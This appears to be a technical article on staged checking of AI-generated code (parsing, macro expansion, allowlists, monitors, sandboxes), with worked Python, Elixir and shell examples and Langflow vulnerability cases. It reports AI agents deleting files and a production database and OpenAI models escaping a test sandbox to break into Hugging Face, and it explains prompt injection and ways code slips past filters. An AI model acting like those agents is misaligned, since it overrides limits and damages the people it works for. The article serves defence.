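# Checking model-generated code in stages before it runs: expansion, static analysis and sandboxing

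## What staged checking is meant to prevent

A *generated program* is code that an AI model has written for execution. Many systems run generated programs immediately, before anyone has read them. Staged checking examines each program first. A parser breaks down the text and expands any shorthand in it. A filter rejects constructs that are not on a permitted list, and an analyser works out what the remaining program could do. The program runs only after these checks, inside a sandbox, which is an environment that limits what the program can reach regardless of its code.

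The systems described here leave little time for a person to read generated code before it runs. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for generated Python developed at Capital One and describes the settings that call for one. An AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) may write its next several steps as a short program, which can express more than a list of single tool calls, and the program has to run immediately. Other software maintains a company's test suite unattended, and having a person approve every snippet would defeat the purpose of automating the work. Data analysis is another case. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes an internal tool that took a question in plain language, had a model turn it into Python, and ran the result. The person asking the question may not know any Python and so could not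 check the code.

### Where the harm comes from

Sometimes the model simply makes a mistake. A developer asked OpenAI's Codex for a script to delete Python's cache folders, and the script emptied the whole drive, as Gizmochina (2026) reported from the developer's own post. The fault was a backslash in front of a quotation mark, which works in some command-line settings but fails when one Windows command interpreter passes the text to another. In September 2026 another developer described losing 48,218 files to Anthropic's Claude Code in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment and mistook Windows junctions (pointers to folders elsewhere) for real folders, so it followed them into the live files. The error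 is an ordinary one, although the evidence for the exact figures is thin because the developer has since deleted the post.

The damage a mistake can do depends on what the program has permission to touch. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups, in a single call to the company's cloud provider. Rempe (2025), in *LLMs Writing Code?*, lists excessive privileges as a separate risk because they let one bad line cause damage across a whole system.

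Attackers can also cause harm by planting instructions in data the model reads, an attack called prompt injection. The model takes in web pages, emails and spreadsheets as text, and it can't reliably tell which sentences to analyse and which to obey. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks "agent goal hijack" first on its list for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entry as malicious content that alters an agent's objectives. NVIDIA's security testers conclude that if a model follows untrusted input, the code it writes is also untrusted, however reputable the model.

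The remaining source is a model that pursues something its user did not ask for. In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on hacking exercises with their usual safeguards lowered, and they were looking for the answers, as Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*. SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* quotes a statement in which OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of that evaluation group and an outside contractor, found that the agents had coordinated the break-in over several days on an unsanctioned message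 board.

Mistakes, planted instructions and a model pursuing a goal can all do the same damage, such as deleting a file, but they differ in how hard anyone is working to get past the checks. No one is trying to evade the checks when a model makes a mistake, so a filter for common blunders will stop a fair share of them. An attacker who plants instructions may have a copy of the filter and can keep trying until something passes. A capable model with a goal can do this searching itself. OpenAI reported that its agents used a substantial amount of computation on getting open internet access. A filter's good record against mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it will stop the other two.

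### A policy and three programs

Take a small task. A user has a file, `sales.csv`, and wants the total of its `amount` column. The operator of the system has a *policy*, a written rule saying what a program may read, write, contact and consume:

- it may read `sales.csv` and no other data file;
- it may return one number;
- it may write no files and use no network;
- it may take at most 2 seconds and 256 MB of memory.

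Program A does the obvious thing. It turns the text in each cell into a number and adds the numbers up.

```python
import csv

def total(path):
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        return sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f))

result = total("sales.csv")
```

Program B contains the same function, word for word, with one extra line above it and a helper elsewhere in the program.

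```python
def logged(func):
    def wrapper(path):
        value = func(path)
        with open("totals.log", "a") as log:
            log.write(f"{value}\n")
        return value
    return wrapper

@logged
def total(path):
    ...   # exactly as in program A
```

The line `@logged` is a decorator, Python shorthand that here passes `total` to `logged` and replaces `total` with the result. Every later call to `total` then also writes to a log file. Someone who read only the summing function would see nothing wrong. In languages with macros, shorthand that the language replaces with longer code before running it, a macro could hide the same write. Program B may well be innocent, since keeping a log is normal, but it still breaks the policy.

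Program C changes one word of program A.

```python
        return sum(eval(row["amount"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f))
```

Python's `eval` runs a string as code while the program is running, which is called *runtime evaluation*. Program C therefore counts a cell containing `3*4` as 12, where program A would stop with an error. It also runs any other Python expression it finds in a cell, with all of its own permissions. Program C can therefore comply with the policy on one file and break it on the next, even though its code hasn't changed. This makes it much harder to analyse than the other two programs.

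### What each stage has to work with

The stages differ mainly in what they take as input. Parsing turns the program's text into a *syntax tree*, which has one node for each construct, such as a function, a call or a call's argument. *Expansion* rewrites shorthand such as `@logged` into the plainer code it stands for. The next stage compares the tree with an *allowlist*, a list of what the policy permits, and refuses everything else. It can detect a call to `eval` but can't determine what the call will do.

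*Static analysis* examines a program without running it and covers every path the program might take on every input it might receive. The sandbox monitors what the program actually does in one run, on one file, with the real contents of the cells. It needs no predictions, but it can't observe anything until the program is running.

Shinde and colleagues describe a checker that, in roughly this order, parses the program, checks the syntax tree against a subset of Python chosen by the operator, and adds controls such as time limits on calls to outside tools. It then executes the result statement by statement.

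### Misses, false alarms and soundness

A checker can be wrong in two ways. It raises a *false alarm* when it refuses a program that would have followed the policy, and it has a *miss* when it passes a program that can violate the policy. An analysis is *sound* if it never has a miss and *complete* if it never raises a false alarm.

Shinde and colleagues tested their checker on 634 short programs. It blocked all 470 unsafe ones and correctly ran 98.1 per cent of the 164 safe ones, with about three false alarms. This is a good result, but it doesn't establish soundness, which would mean that the checker blocks every possible unsafe program. Another model had inserted the unsafe code to fit twelve known types of weakness, and other unsafe programs may fit none of them.

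Any guarantee also depends on a *trusted base*, the parts of the system that must be correct for the protection to hold. In the sales example, it includes the parser, the checker, the Python interpreter and the operating system. People tend to include too few parts in it. In OpenAI's test environment, the models' only permitted route out was a proxy server for fetching software packages, so their confinement depended on that proxy being secure. SC Media reports that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in it.

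"Safe" here means only that the program keeps to the policy when it runs. If program A added up the wrong column, its answer would be wrong, but it would still be safe to run. Besides scoring safety, Shinde and colleagues checked on 361 samples that programs gave the expected output under STELP, and all of them did. This shows that the checker doesn't distort the programs it runs. It doesn't show that a program answers the question its user asked, which they assume it does.

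Code that runs safely can still leave the software it becomes part of vulnerable. For example, a model asked for a login page may write one that builds database queries carelessly. The page does no harm in a sandbox, but once it is on the public internet, strangers can read the database. Rempe lists such code separately from prompt injection and excessive privileges, and scanners for it look for different things than a policy checker does.

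### Why no checker is perfect

No checker for an interesting policy can always finish, catch every violation and never raise a false alarm. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, which proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a property that depends only on what the program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do.

The argument is short enough to give for the rule against writing files. Suppose someone has built `never_writes`, which takes any program, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program will never write a file. Now take any calculation `q` that writes nothing itself, and any input `i`, and construct this program:

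```python
def t():
    q(i)
    open("out.txt", "w")
```

The second line runs only if `q(i)` finishes, so `t` writes a file exactly when `q` halts on `i`. `never_writes(t)` would therefore determine whether `q(i)` runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every `q` and `i` (the halting problem), so `never_writes` cannot exist. The same reasoning rules out a perfect network checker if the second line opens a network connection instead.

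Møller and Schwartzbach, in *Static Program Analysis*, therefore treat approximation as generally unavoidable in automated reasoning about software. *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction from the École normale supérieure in Paris, lists the options: a tool may fail to terminate, be unsound, or be incomplete. A gate in front of an interpreter should be incomplete. It can refuse `t` because the program contains a call that opens a file for writing, without determining whether that call is ever reached. Rice's theorem does not apply to this check, because whether a construct appears in the text is a question about form. If `q(i)` does run forever, the refusal is a false alarm, and the user loses a program that would have written nothing.

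Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a checker that refuses every program is sound. It is harder to build a sound checker that still accepts program A.

The two-second limit makes a perfect checker possible in principle, because a program that must stop soon can do only finitely many things, but checking them all is impractical. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) point out in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* that "halts within 100 steps" is decidable, because the program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time and a checker can simulate it on every possible input of that length. With 256 possible values per symbol, there are about 10^241 such inputs, and a program running for two seconds on a modern processor can take billions of steps rather than 100.

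### Three ways to enforce a policy

Static enforcement refuses a program before it runs. A system can also monitor the program as it runs and intervene, or rewrite the program before running it. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) identified which policies a run-time monitor could possibly enforce. The 2006 paper corrected that account and extended it to program rewriting.

Static checking must accept or reject a program in finite time, so it can enforce all decidable properties but only approximate the others. For example, a checker could guarantee termination by accepting only programs that halt within 100 steps, but it would also reject every program that takes longer to finish.

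**Monitoring** avoids the halting problem by checking each step just before the program takes it. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a program that must never write to a disk's boot sector. No static check can decide this for all programs, but a monitor can detect that the next step is such a write and stop the program. Schneider describes monitors as small automata. An automaton that forbids sending messages after reading a file needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it from the first state to the second, which has no transition for a send, so an attempt to send ends the program.

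A monitor observes only the current run, so it can enforce only what computer scientists call *safety properties*. In Schneider's formulation, the policy must be a test that each execution passes or fails on its own. An execution that has failed cannot later pass by continuing, and any failure must be detectable after finitely many steps. The sales policy's bans on writing and on network use meet these conditions. "The program eventually finishes" does not, because a program that is still running might yet finish. Restrictions on information flow don't either, because whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been in another run, with a different secret.

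Even a safety property can be unenforceable if the monitor has no way to intervene. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor cannot enforce because time keeps passing even if it stops the program. The two-second limit in the sales policy has the same problem. A monitor can make sure that the program stops within two seconds, but not that the user has an answer by then.

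A monitor also works only if it catches every relevant event and the program cannot tamper with it. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some obscure, and the definition of "send" must cover them all.

**Rewriting** changes the program before it runs. Hamlen and colleagues set two conditions on a rewriter *R*, for a policy *P* and any program *M*:

1. *R*(*M*) satisfies *P*.
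2. If *M* already satisfied *P*, then *R*(*M*) is equivalent to *M*.

A rewriter can enforce some policies that the other methods cannot, because it never has to determine whether *M* was good or bad. Suppose a directory holds a secret file, and the policy is that programs must behave just as they would if the file did not exist. Neither a static check nor a monitor can enforce this exactly, since it requires comparing the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter replaces the operation that lists the directory with one that leaves the secret file out. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it. However, no rewriter can enforce the policy "halts on at least one input" if it must also keep good programs equivalent in the sense of halting on the same inputs.

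Static checks are useful even though monitoring is, in theory, strictly more powerful, since a monitor could run any static check when the program loads. A static check rejects a program before it has changed anything, and it adds no run-time overhead. A monitor may stop a program halfway through, when the work already done has to be undone. Hamlen and colleagues add that the ranking assumes both mechanisms have the same information. If a static checker has the source code and the monitor has only machine code, which has lost some of that information, each may be able to enforce policies that the other cannot. For program C, the static checker lacks information because it has access to the call to `eval` but not to the contents of the cells, while a monitor can stop a forbidden write when a cell attempts one.

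## Parsing the program and expanding it into simpler forms

Searching a generated program's text for forbidden words works badly. The search can flag a harmless `open` in a comment and miss a call to a file-deleting function imported under the name `tidy`. The first stage therefore parses the text into a syntax tree and rewrites the tree until only a few kinds of construct remain, so later checks have fewer to handle. In many languages, however, this rewriting runs part of the program before those checks.

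### From text to a small core language

First, the parser turns program B's call to open its log, `open("totals.log", "a")`, into a call node with the name `open` and two strings below it. It discards spacing and comments. The parser should match the exact language version that will run the program, or the checker may examine a different program from the one that runs. This is easy in Python because the standard `ast` module uses the interpreter's own parser.

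Next, the checker works out what each name refers to. After `from os import remove as tidy`, a call to `tidy` deletes a file, so the checker should record it as a call to `os.remove`. The checker can't always resolve names in Python, because a program can change what a name refers to while it runs. A strict checker rejects calls to any name it can't resolve.

Then come macros. Python has none, but Elixir, a language common in web servers, relies on them heavily. Elixir's *Macro*, the reference page on the subject, compares a macro with an ordinary function. Each prints its argument and returns it. Given `1 + 2`, the function prints `3`, while the macro prints this:

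```elixir
{:+, [line: 3], [1, 2]}
```

That is the syntax tree for the sum, with the operator, the source line number and the two operands. A macro takes trees like this one and returns a new tree, which the compiler puts in place of the macro call. The new tree may contain further macro calls, so the checker has to repeat the process until none remain. Elixir's `expand` function keeps expanding a node until it can't be expanded further, but it works only on the node at the top of the tree, so the checker has to visit each node to expand the macros further down.

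Name resolution and macro expansion can't be entirely separate steps. An Elixir program can declare `My` as an alias for `MyHelpers`, and the compiler must apply that alias before it can tell which macro a call refers to. A macro can also introduce a variable, such as `value`, with the same name as one in the surrounding code. Elixir tells the two apart using hidden labels on the syntax tree's nodes, so a checker that compares only names will confuse them.

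*Lowering* then translates the whole program into a core language, which has fewer constructs. For example, a `for` loop might become a `while` loop.

Expansion makes it harder to explain why the checker refused a program. Pombrio and Krishnamurthi (2014), in *Resugaring*, point out that it obscures the link between the program someone wrote and the program the computer evaluates. The checker therefore needs a map back to the source, so that it can point to a line the model or the user would recognise. In Elixir, the line notes provide this map, but a tree that a macro builds has none unless the macro's author asks for them. When they are missing, the checker can use the line of the macro call. Elixir code can also carry a "generated" mark, which may cause the compiler and other tools to omit certain warnings. A security checker should ignore that mark, because an attacker's macro could set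 it.

### Program B before and after

In program B, the first rewrite replaces the `@logged` line with the function call it stands for:

```python
def total(path):
    ...   # exactly as in program A

total = logged(total)
result = total("sales.csv")
```

The second rewrite replaces `logged(total)` with the function it returns:

```python
def plain_total(path):
    ...   # the body of total in program A

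def total(path):
    value = plain_total(path)
    with open("totals.log", "a") as log:
        log.write(f"{value}\n")
    return value

result = total("sales.csv")
```

Now the write is inside the function that the last line calls, and a checker can connect the two. Unlike a mere change of notation, this step is valid only because the program defines `logged` once, never reassigns it, and uses it only to build the wrapper. If `logged` came from a library, the checker would need the library's code too.

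A simple filter could have found the write in the original program B, since the helper contains it explicitly. Expansion matters more when the write comes from a macro in another file, because the program's own text then doesn't include it.

Expansion leaves Program C unchanged. Its call to `eval` is already in its simplest form, and the code that `eval` will run is still in the cells of `sales.csv`.

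### What a smaller language saves

A checker needs a rule for every construct in the language it examines, and it may miss problems in a construct that was forgotten. Translating programs into a smaller language first reduces the number of rules needed. *The Essence of JavaScript* (Guha, Saftoiu and Krishnamurthi, 2015; a corrected edition of a 2010 paper) translates JavaScript, without `eval`, into a core language called λJS, whose definition fits on three pages. `obj.x` and `obj["x"]` mean the same thing in JavaScript, so λJS keeps only the second. A `return` becomes a jump to the end of the function, using the same construct as `break`.

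Suppose a policy forbids scripts from using `XMLHttpRequest`, a field of the browser's `window` object that lets them contact a server. A checker for full JavaScript needs rules for `window.XMLHttpRequest`, for `window["XMLHttpRequest"]`, and for the bare name `XMLHttpRequest`, because global variables are fields of `window`. It also needs a rule for the `with` statement, inside which a bare name can refer to a field of any chosen object. In λJS all of these become field lookups, so one rule covers them.

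Lowering also makes hidden steps explicit. The JavaScript standard specifies `x + y` as a 15-step procedure that relies on three pages of further definitions. Much of this procedure concerns converting the operands, and a conversion can call a method that the program defines. Guha and colleagues found that the procedure needs only four basic operations: adding numbers, joining strings, converting numbers to strings, and converting strings to numbers. λJS expresses everything else as ordinary tests and calls.

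This exposed a security hole in a wrapper function that Guha and colleagues wrote to enforce the rule about `XMLHttpRequest`. They replaced every field lookup with a call to the wrapper, which compared the requested name with the forbidden one and looked up the field only if they differed. They proved the wrapper safe in λJS, but their checker rejected the same few lines written in JavaScript. The translated code showed that if the requested name is an object, JavaScript turns it into a string by calling the object's own conversion method, and does so after the comparison. An attacker's object could therefore differ from the forbidden name during the comparison and then convert to that name for the lookup. They fixed the wrapper by making it accept only plain strings. A person reading the JavaScript version could easily have missed the problem, because the conversion doesn't appear in the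 code.

### How small the core should be

The repaired wrapper grows from four lines of JavaScript to 200 lines of λJS. *Slimming Languages by Reducing Sugar* (Li, Pombrio and colleagues, 2015) studies this growth in λS5, a later core language for JavaScript's strict mode. A function that returns its argument, `function iden(x){return x;}`, becomes 41 lines because the translation has to allow for everything JavaScript permits. Another part of the program might use `iden` to construct objects, look it up by name on the global object, or call it with too many arguments. If the translator may assume that none of this happens, the function shrinks to one line.

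The extra code meant that people could no longer follow the output when something went wrong, and some who had tried to build on the language gave up. It did not slow down the tools that Li and colleagues had built. They saw similar growth in a translation of Python. Their remedy, adopting the simplifying assumptions, is risky for a security gate because an attacker will look for a program that breaks those assumptions. The gate would have to refuse any program that it couldn't show to respect them.

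In *JSAI*, Kashyap, Dewey and colleagues (2014) raised a different objection, judging λJS too low-level for the sound static analyser they were building for JavaScript. Translating to λJS enlarged the code and discarded structure that a precise analysis needs. Their own core language, notJS, divides the complexity between the translator and the core. For example, it keeps JavaScript's `for..in` loop, which goes through an object's property names, mostly intact so that the analyser can reason about it more precisely.

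notJS does make the hidden conversions explicit. Somewhat simplified, `x + y` becomes:

```
if x is a primitive value:  a := x
else:                       a := x.valueOf()    (may run the program's own code)
if y is a primitive value:  b := y
else:                       b := y.valueOf()    (may run the program's own code)
result := a + b
```

The last line illustrates the main design decision in notJS, which is to separate *pure expressions* from *statements*. Pure expressions always finish, never raise an exception and have no side effects, while statements carry no such guarantee. JavaScript's syntax doesn't show which expressions are pure, because even a `+` may call a method that loops forever. Once the translator has moved the conversions into their own statements, the remaining addition is pure. The analyser can evaluate it in a single step and has to consider exceptions and side effects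 only at statements. An earlier design without this separation needed more complicated reasoning about the rules and three times as many *continuations*, which record what the program still has to do after the current step.

A translation is useful only if it preserves what programs do. Kashyap and colleagues ran more than a million JavaScript programs both through their translator and interpreter and through SpiderMonkey, the engine in Firefox, and the output was identical every time. Most of those programs were random, and only 243 were written by hand to exercise particular features or taken from existing test collections. In an earlier, smaller test, Guha and colleagues ran about 5,000 lines of Mozilla's test suite through λJS, compared the results with three engines and also found no difference. Both results are good evidence that the translations handle ordinary code, but weaker evidence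 that they would hold up against someone searching for a program that the translator gets wrong. Neither test covers `eval`, which λJS leaves out and for which JSAI only issues a warning.

Mistakes in this stage do cause later analysis to miss problems. While formalising their own design, Kashyap and colleagues found previously unknown soundness bugs in TAJS, a leading JavaScript analyser that had no formal account of its translation. One group of bugs involved `try`, `catch` and `finally`, where control can jump in ways that aren't visible in the source code. Translators are also large programs. *One Down, 699 to Go* (2021), a paper on generating such translations automatically, notes that the λJS rule for function declarations alone takes around 50 lines of Haskell. Unless the pipeline runs the translated program instead of the original, all of this code is part of the trusted base.

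### Shell commands

AI agents often write shell commands, which are hard to expand before they run. Under The Open Group's standard for Unix shells (2024), a shell splits its input into words and operators, parses them into commands, and only then expands each word to get the command's name and arguments. According to *3.5 Shell Expansions* in GNU's manual for Bash, a widely used shell, Bash expands braces first, then home-directory shorthand (`~`), variables, arithmetic and nested commands. It then splits the results into words, replaces wildcards with matching filenames and removes quotation marks.

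Take a command that is meant to empty a temporary folder:

| Stage | If `CACHE` is `/tmp/run` | If `CACHE` has no value |
|---|---|---|
| As written | `rm -r $CACHE/*` | `rm -r $CACHE/*` |
| After variables | `rm -r /tmp/run/*` | `rm -r /*` |
| After wildcards | deletes the contents of that folder | tries to delete everything on the machine |

A checker that reads the first row gets the same text in both cases. To tell them apart, it needs the value of the variable and the contents of the disk at the moment the command runs, and both can change after the check.

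Nested commands are harder to check. GNU's *10.4.1 The Stages of Word Expansion* explains that the shell replaces `$(cat foo)` with the output of the inner command. To find out what `rm $(cat old_files.txt)` will delete, a checker would have to run `cat` first, and an inner command could itself do damage. Expansion also happens outside a command's arguments. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), which models expansion as a machine with seven states, lists assignments, redirections, loops and pattern matches among the places where it happens.

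Few tools analyse shell scripts rigorously. *ShellFuzzer* (2024) cites ABash, a static analyser that has found real bugs in open-source scripts but guarantees neither soundness nor completeness because the shell language is so dynamic.

A pipeline can avoid most of the problem by not using a shell. Python's `subprocess.run(["rm", "-r", folder])` passes the operating system a list of words, and no variable, wildcard or nested command in that list will expand. A monitor can inspect the list immediately before the call and pass on exactly what it inspected. If an agent must have a shell, the gate can accept only commands made of fixed words, but it will then refuse many harmless commands.

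### When preparation runs the program

A macro is ordinary code that runs during compilation. The Elixir macro that printed a syntax tree did so then, and it could have read a file instead. *Dynamic code generation*, a discussion on the Elixir forum, includes a test in which a module contains a print statement followed by a call to a macro that also prints. The macro's message appears first and the print statement runs second, both while the compiler is still building the module. A checker that uses the Elixir compiler to expand a program may therefore run some of it before checking it.

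Macros of this kind originated in Lisp. In Common Lisp, even reading the text can execute code, because a special notation makes the Lisp reader evaluate an expression immediately. A checker has to use the language's setting that turns this off. Rust projects can include a build script that runs on the developer's machine before the compiler compiles the main program. Some languages also let programmers mark ordinary functions to run at compile time.

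Python has no macros, yet it has the same problem, because defining a function can run code. Here is a variant of program A:

```python
def total(path, currency=open("currency.txt").read()):
    ...   # exactly as in program A
```

Python works out default values when it defines the function, so it reads `currency.txt` even if nothing ever calls `total`. That breaks the sales policy, which allows the program to read only `sales.csv`. Decorators also run at definition, so Python calls `logged` when it defines `total`. Importing a file runs all of its top-level code, so a checker that imports a generated program to list its functions also runs the program.

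In some languages this makes it unclear when to run a static check. *GNU epsilon* (2012) describes an extensible language in which programs can keep redefining parts of themselves as they run, so there may be no finished program to analyse. It suggests running the analysis after each top-level expression. That can help a programmer find errors, but it can't serve as a gate, because each expression has already run by the time it is analysed.

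### The Langflow validator

Langflow, a tool for building AI agents and workflows, did not account for this in its service for checking whether submitted Python code is valid. *CVE-2025-3248 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records that in versions before 1.3.0 a remote attacker could use the service to run arbitrary code without logging in. NVD published the entry on 7 April 2025, and by 5 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were known to exploit.

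The first repair added authentication, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. IBM's *Remote Code Execution via Code Validation Endpoint* (2026), published in July, explains that the validator still compiled and executed submitted code, including default arguments and decorators, so any logged-in user could take control of the server process. Version 1.10.1 removed the execution and left only a compilation check. IBM's *Langflow OSS Authenticated Remote Code Execution (RCE) vulnerability* (2026), corrected in October, adds that restrictions introduced in version 1.9.0 had not fixed the service.

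The same mistake turned up in a part of Langflow that handles generated programs. NVD's *CVE-2026-33873 Detail* describes an assistant that asked a model for Python code and executed that code during its validation phase. GitHub's advisory for the flaw, *GHSA-V8HW-MH8C-JXFC* (2026), traces it to a step that built the generated class and created an object from it. An attacker needed access to the assistant and some influence over the model's answer. The flaw may matter little on a developer's own machine, but it could expose files and passwords on a shared server. The advisory warns that the default settings, which include automatic login, may increase the exposure.

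### Expanding a program safely

The simplest remedy is to execute nothing during validation. In Python, `ast.parse` builds the tree and `compile` translates it to bytecode, and neither runs the program. This is enough to check syntax, and later stages can examine the output. GitHub's advisory also recommends validating code without executing it. If a system must run generated code, the advisory recommends getting explicit approval first and then using a hardened sandbox outside the main server process.

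Languages with macros leave less choice about whether to expand before checking, since the checker can't examine code that a macro hasn't produced yet. The operator can limit generated programs to macros from an approved library. Expansion then runs trusted code on untrusted input, which is less risky than running untrusted macros. If programs may define their own macros, the expander needs a sandbox as strict as the one for the final run, with no access to the network, passwords or the user's data. The next stage should treat the expanded tree as untrusted, because a hostile macro may have taken over the expander.

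The expander also needs limits on time, memory and output size. A macro can expand into a call to itself and never finish, or it can finish but produce far too much code. Suppose a program has 30 macros. The first expands into two copies of a number, and each of the others expands into two calls to the one before it. One call to the last macro then produces 2^30 numbers, which is more than a billion. The size limit must still allow for legitimate growth, since λS5 turns one line into 41. The parser needs limits as well. According to Python's documentation, a sufficiently large or complex string can crash the interpreter while it builds the tree, which is a good reason to parse in a separate process.

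The pipeline should execute the expanded program it checked and discard the original text. Expanding the text again could give a different result, because a macro can read the clock, a file or an environment variable. A macro could even produce harmless code only when it detects the checker's sandbox. Python's `compile` accepts a syntax tree, so a pipeline can compile the same tree it checked.

With a core language, this rule also takes the translator out of the trusted base for safety. If the checker approves a λJS program and an interpreter runs that same program, a translation mistake can produce a wrong answer but cannot get a forbidden action past the check. The interpreter still has to be correct. Guha and colleagues wrote theirs in about 100 lines, short enough for a person to inspect, but an interpreter that simple is slower than a production engine. Translating the core program back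 into JavaScript would recover the speed, but it would also return a translator to the trusted base and reintroduce the hidden conversions that lowering had exposed.

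## Allowing only a subset of the language

Parsing and expansion produce a syntax tree made of fairly few kinds of construct. The next stage checks the tree against an allowlist and rejects the program if it contains anything that isn't listed. This check is quick and can reject program C before `eval` has run on any cell. How much protection it gives depends on what the list includes and which interpreter runs the program.

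### Why a list of forbidden features fails

An alternative is a denylist, which names the dangerous features and permits everything else. This works badly in Python because there are many ways to do the same thing. A program can delete a file with `os.remove`, with `os.unlink`, with the `unlink` method of a `pathlib` path, or with a shell command. It can also give a function a new name, so a rule against calls to `eval` misses a program that assigns `eval` to `f` and then calls `f`.

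Code can also reach a banned function without naming it. Python values have "dunder" attributes, whose names begin and end with two underscores. Code can follow these from a value to its class, then to related classes, and eventually to much of what the interpreter has loaded. Python's `random` module imports `os`, so if a filter allows `random` and checks only `import` statements, code can still reach `os` through an attribute of `random`. Even a check on attributes can miss some, because `getattr` takes the attribute's name as a string and the `format` method of strings looks up attributes named in its template, and a program can build either string while it runs.

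Forgetting an item is also safer with an allowlist than with a denylist. If an operator leaves something harmless off an allowlist, the checker refuses a good program and someone complains, whereas if the operator leaves something dangerous off a denylist, the bad program runs and perhaps nobody notices. The same difference applies to new language features. Python 3.14 added template strings, which have their own node types, so an allowlist written for Python 3.13 refuses them until someone has reviewed them, while a denylist lets them through.

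### Writing the list

An allowlist for Python needs four parts. For the sales task, a short list that still accepts program A looks like this:

| Part | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Syntax nodes | import, function definition, `with`, `return`, assignment, call, generator expression, attribute, subscript, name, constant |
| Built-in functions | `sum`, `float`, a guarded version of `open` |
| Modules | `csv` |
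| Attributes | `DictReader`, on `csv` only |

The program may also use names that it defines itself, such as `total`.

Program C has the same kinds of node as program A, in the same places, because `float(...)` and `eval(...)` are both calls to a name. The checker therefore can't distinguish the two programs by the list of nodes alone. It refuses program C because `eval` isn't on the list of functions. It should apply this rule wherever a program reads a name, even without calling it, so that `f = eval` fails too.

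Allowing a type of node can permit more than the operator intended. In Python's syntax tree, a function definition has fields for decorators and default values, which can run code. The checker has to require those fields to be empty or examine the expressions inside them. This list excludes Program B in any case, because its log entry uses a formatted string and its helper calls `write`.

The hardest entry is `open`. The policy permits one data file, but program A passes `open` a variable called `path`, so a rule that requires the literal text `"sales.csv"` would reject the program. The pipeline can instead supply its own function under the name `open`, which checks the requested file against the policy at run time and opens it only for reading. A function `read_sales()` with no arguments would leave even less to check. In *Autonomous AI Agents*, the security firm NCC Group recommends this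 approach for Hugging Face's agent library smolagents. It advises operators to limit generated Python to logic, arithmetic, text handling and calls to tools, and to write a constrained tool for each outside service instead of changing the list of permitted imports.

Attributes need an allowlist because permitting a module otherwise permits everything reachable from it. The list should name `csv.DictReader` and not just `csv`, and the checker should reject any program that reassigns `csv`, since that could change what `csv.DictReader` refers to. For values whose type it can't determine, the checker can permit a few method names and reject every name that begins with an underscore. These checks don't limit how often a program uses a permitted operation. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* gives the example of a program that is allowed to use Pillow, a common image library, and fills the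 disk by saving thousands of images.

### Text patterns and tree checks

A pipeline can enforce restrictions by matching text patterns, by checking the syntax tree before running the code in the ordinary interpreter, or by running the code in a separate interpreter that implements only the permitted constructs. Matching text patterns takes the least work and is the weakest method, for the reasons given in the previous section, but some systems use it to supplement a syntax tree check.

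SpatialClaw (Cho, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) is an agent that answers questions about where objects are in images and videos by writing Python, one cell at a time. Before a cell runs, a checker goes through its syntax tree and rejects file access, network access, `exec`, `eval` and direct imports of certain GPU libraries. A second pass uses regular expressions to catch file writes that look like ordinary method calls, such as `.save` and `.to_csv`. If a cell fails, the model gets the reason and tries again. Cells that pass run in an ordinary Python session with NumPy, SciPy and Matplotlib already loaded.

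This is in effect a denylist. The second pass is needed because `table.to_csv(...)` looks like any other method call in a syntax tree, and the checker has no information about what `table` is. Scientific libraries have many differently named methods that write files, and new releases can add more. The filter should catch file-saving calls that a model includes routinely, but it would be a poor defence against someone who reads the list and looks for a method that isn't on it.

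Tree checks are more convincing when the task is narrow. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a model write small Python functions to control a simulated steel-rolling mill. Each function takes the state of the steel slab and returns three numbers, and it may use only `numpy` and `math`. An automated audit begins with 29 checks on the syntax tree, in eight categories. Six of the checks are for security and cover imports, `exec` and `eval`, file access, dunder attributes and forbidden modules. Many of the others test for things the function must do, such as have the right signature, use the list of physically possible actions, and return an answer on every path.

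Siboni and colleagues audited 174 of these programs and found no errors, only warnings. The full audit, which has four further layers, took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. The best-scoring program passed 27 of the 29 checks. One of its two warnings was a false alarm, raised because the check on permitted names didn't recognise a helper function defined inside the program. Programs from other search runs did use dunder attributes or store data on the function object, so the rules against these are useful even when nobody is attacking the system.

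Running the audit tool on all 174 programs exposed five defects in its later layers. Two of them made the tool falsely report that 22 programs broke rules, and another made it report a proof about 63 programs after reasoning about the wrong value. An operator who tests a checker on only a few programs could easily miss such defects.

If the program will run in ordinary Python, the syntax-tree check must block every route to a forbidden function. If it misses one, the program has all the permissions of the process that runs it. A separate interpreter can avoid this problem by not implementing the forbidden operation.

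### smolagents

Hugging Face's smolagents has agents act by writing Python. By default, it runs their code in its own interpreter, `LocalPythonExecutor`, which loads the syntax tree and executes it operation by operation, according to the *smolagents documentation*. According to the early documentation, the interpreter restricted imports to a list, capped the number of operations, and refused any operation its developers hadn't defined. Hugging Face had seen no damage in use but warned that the interpreter was "not watertight".

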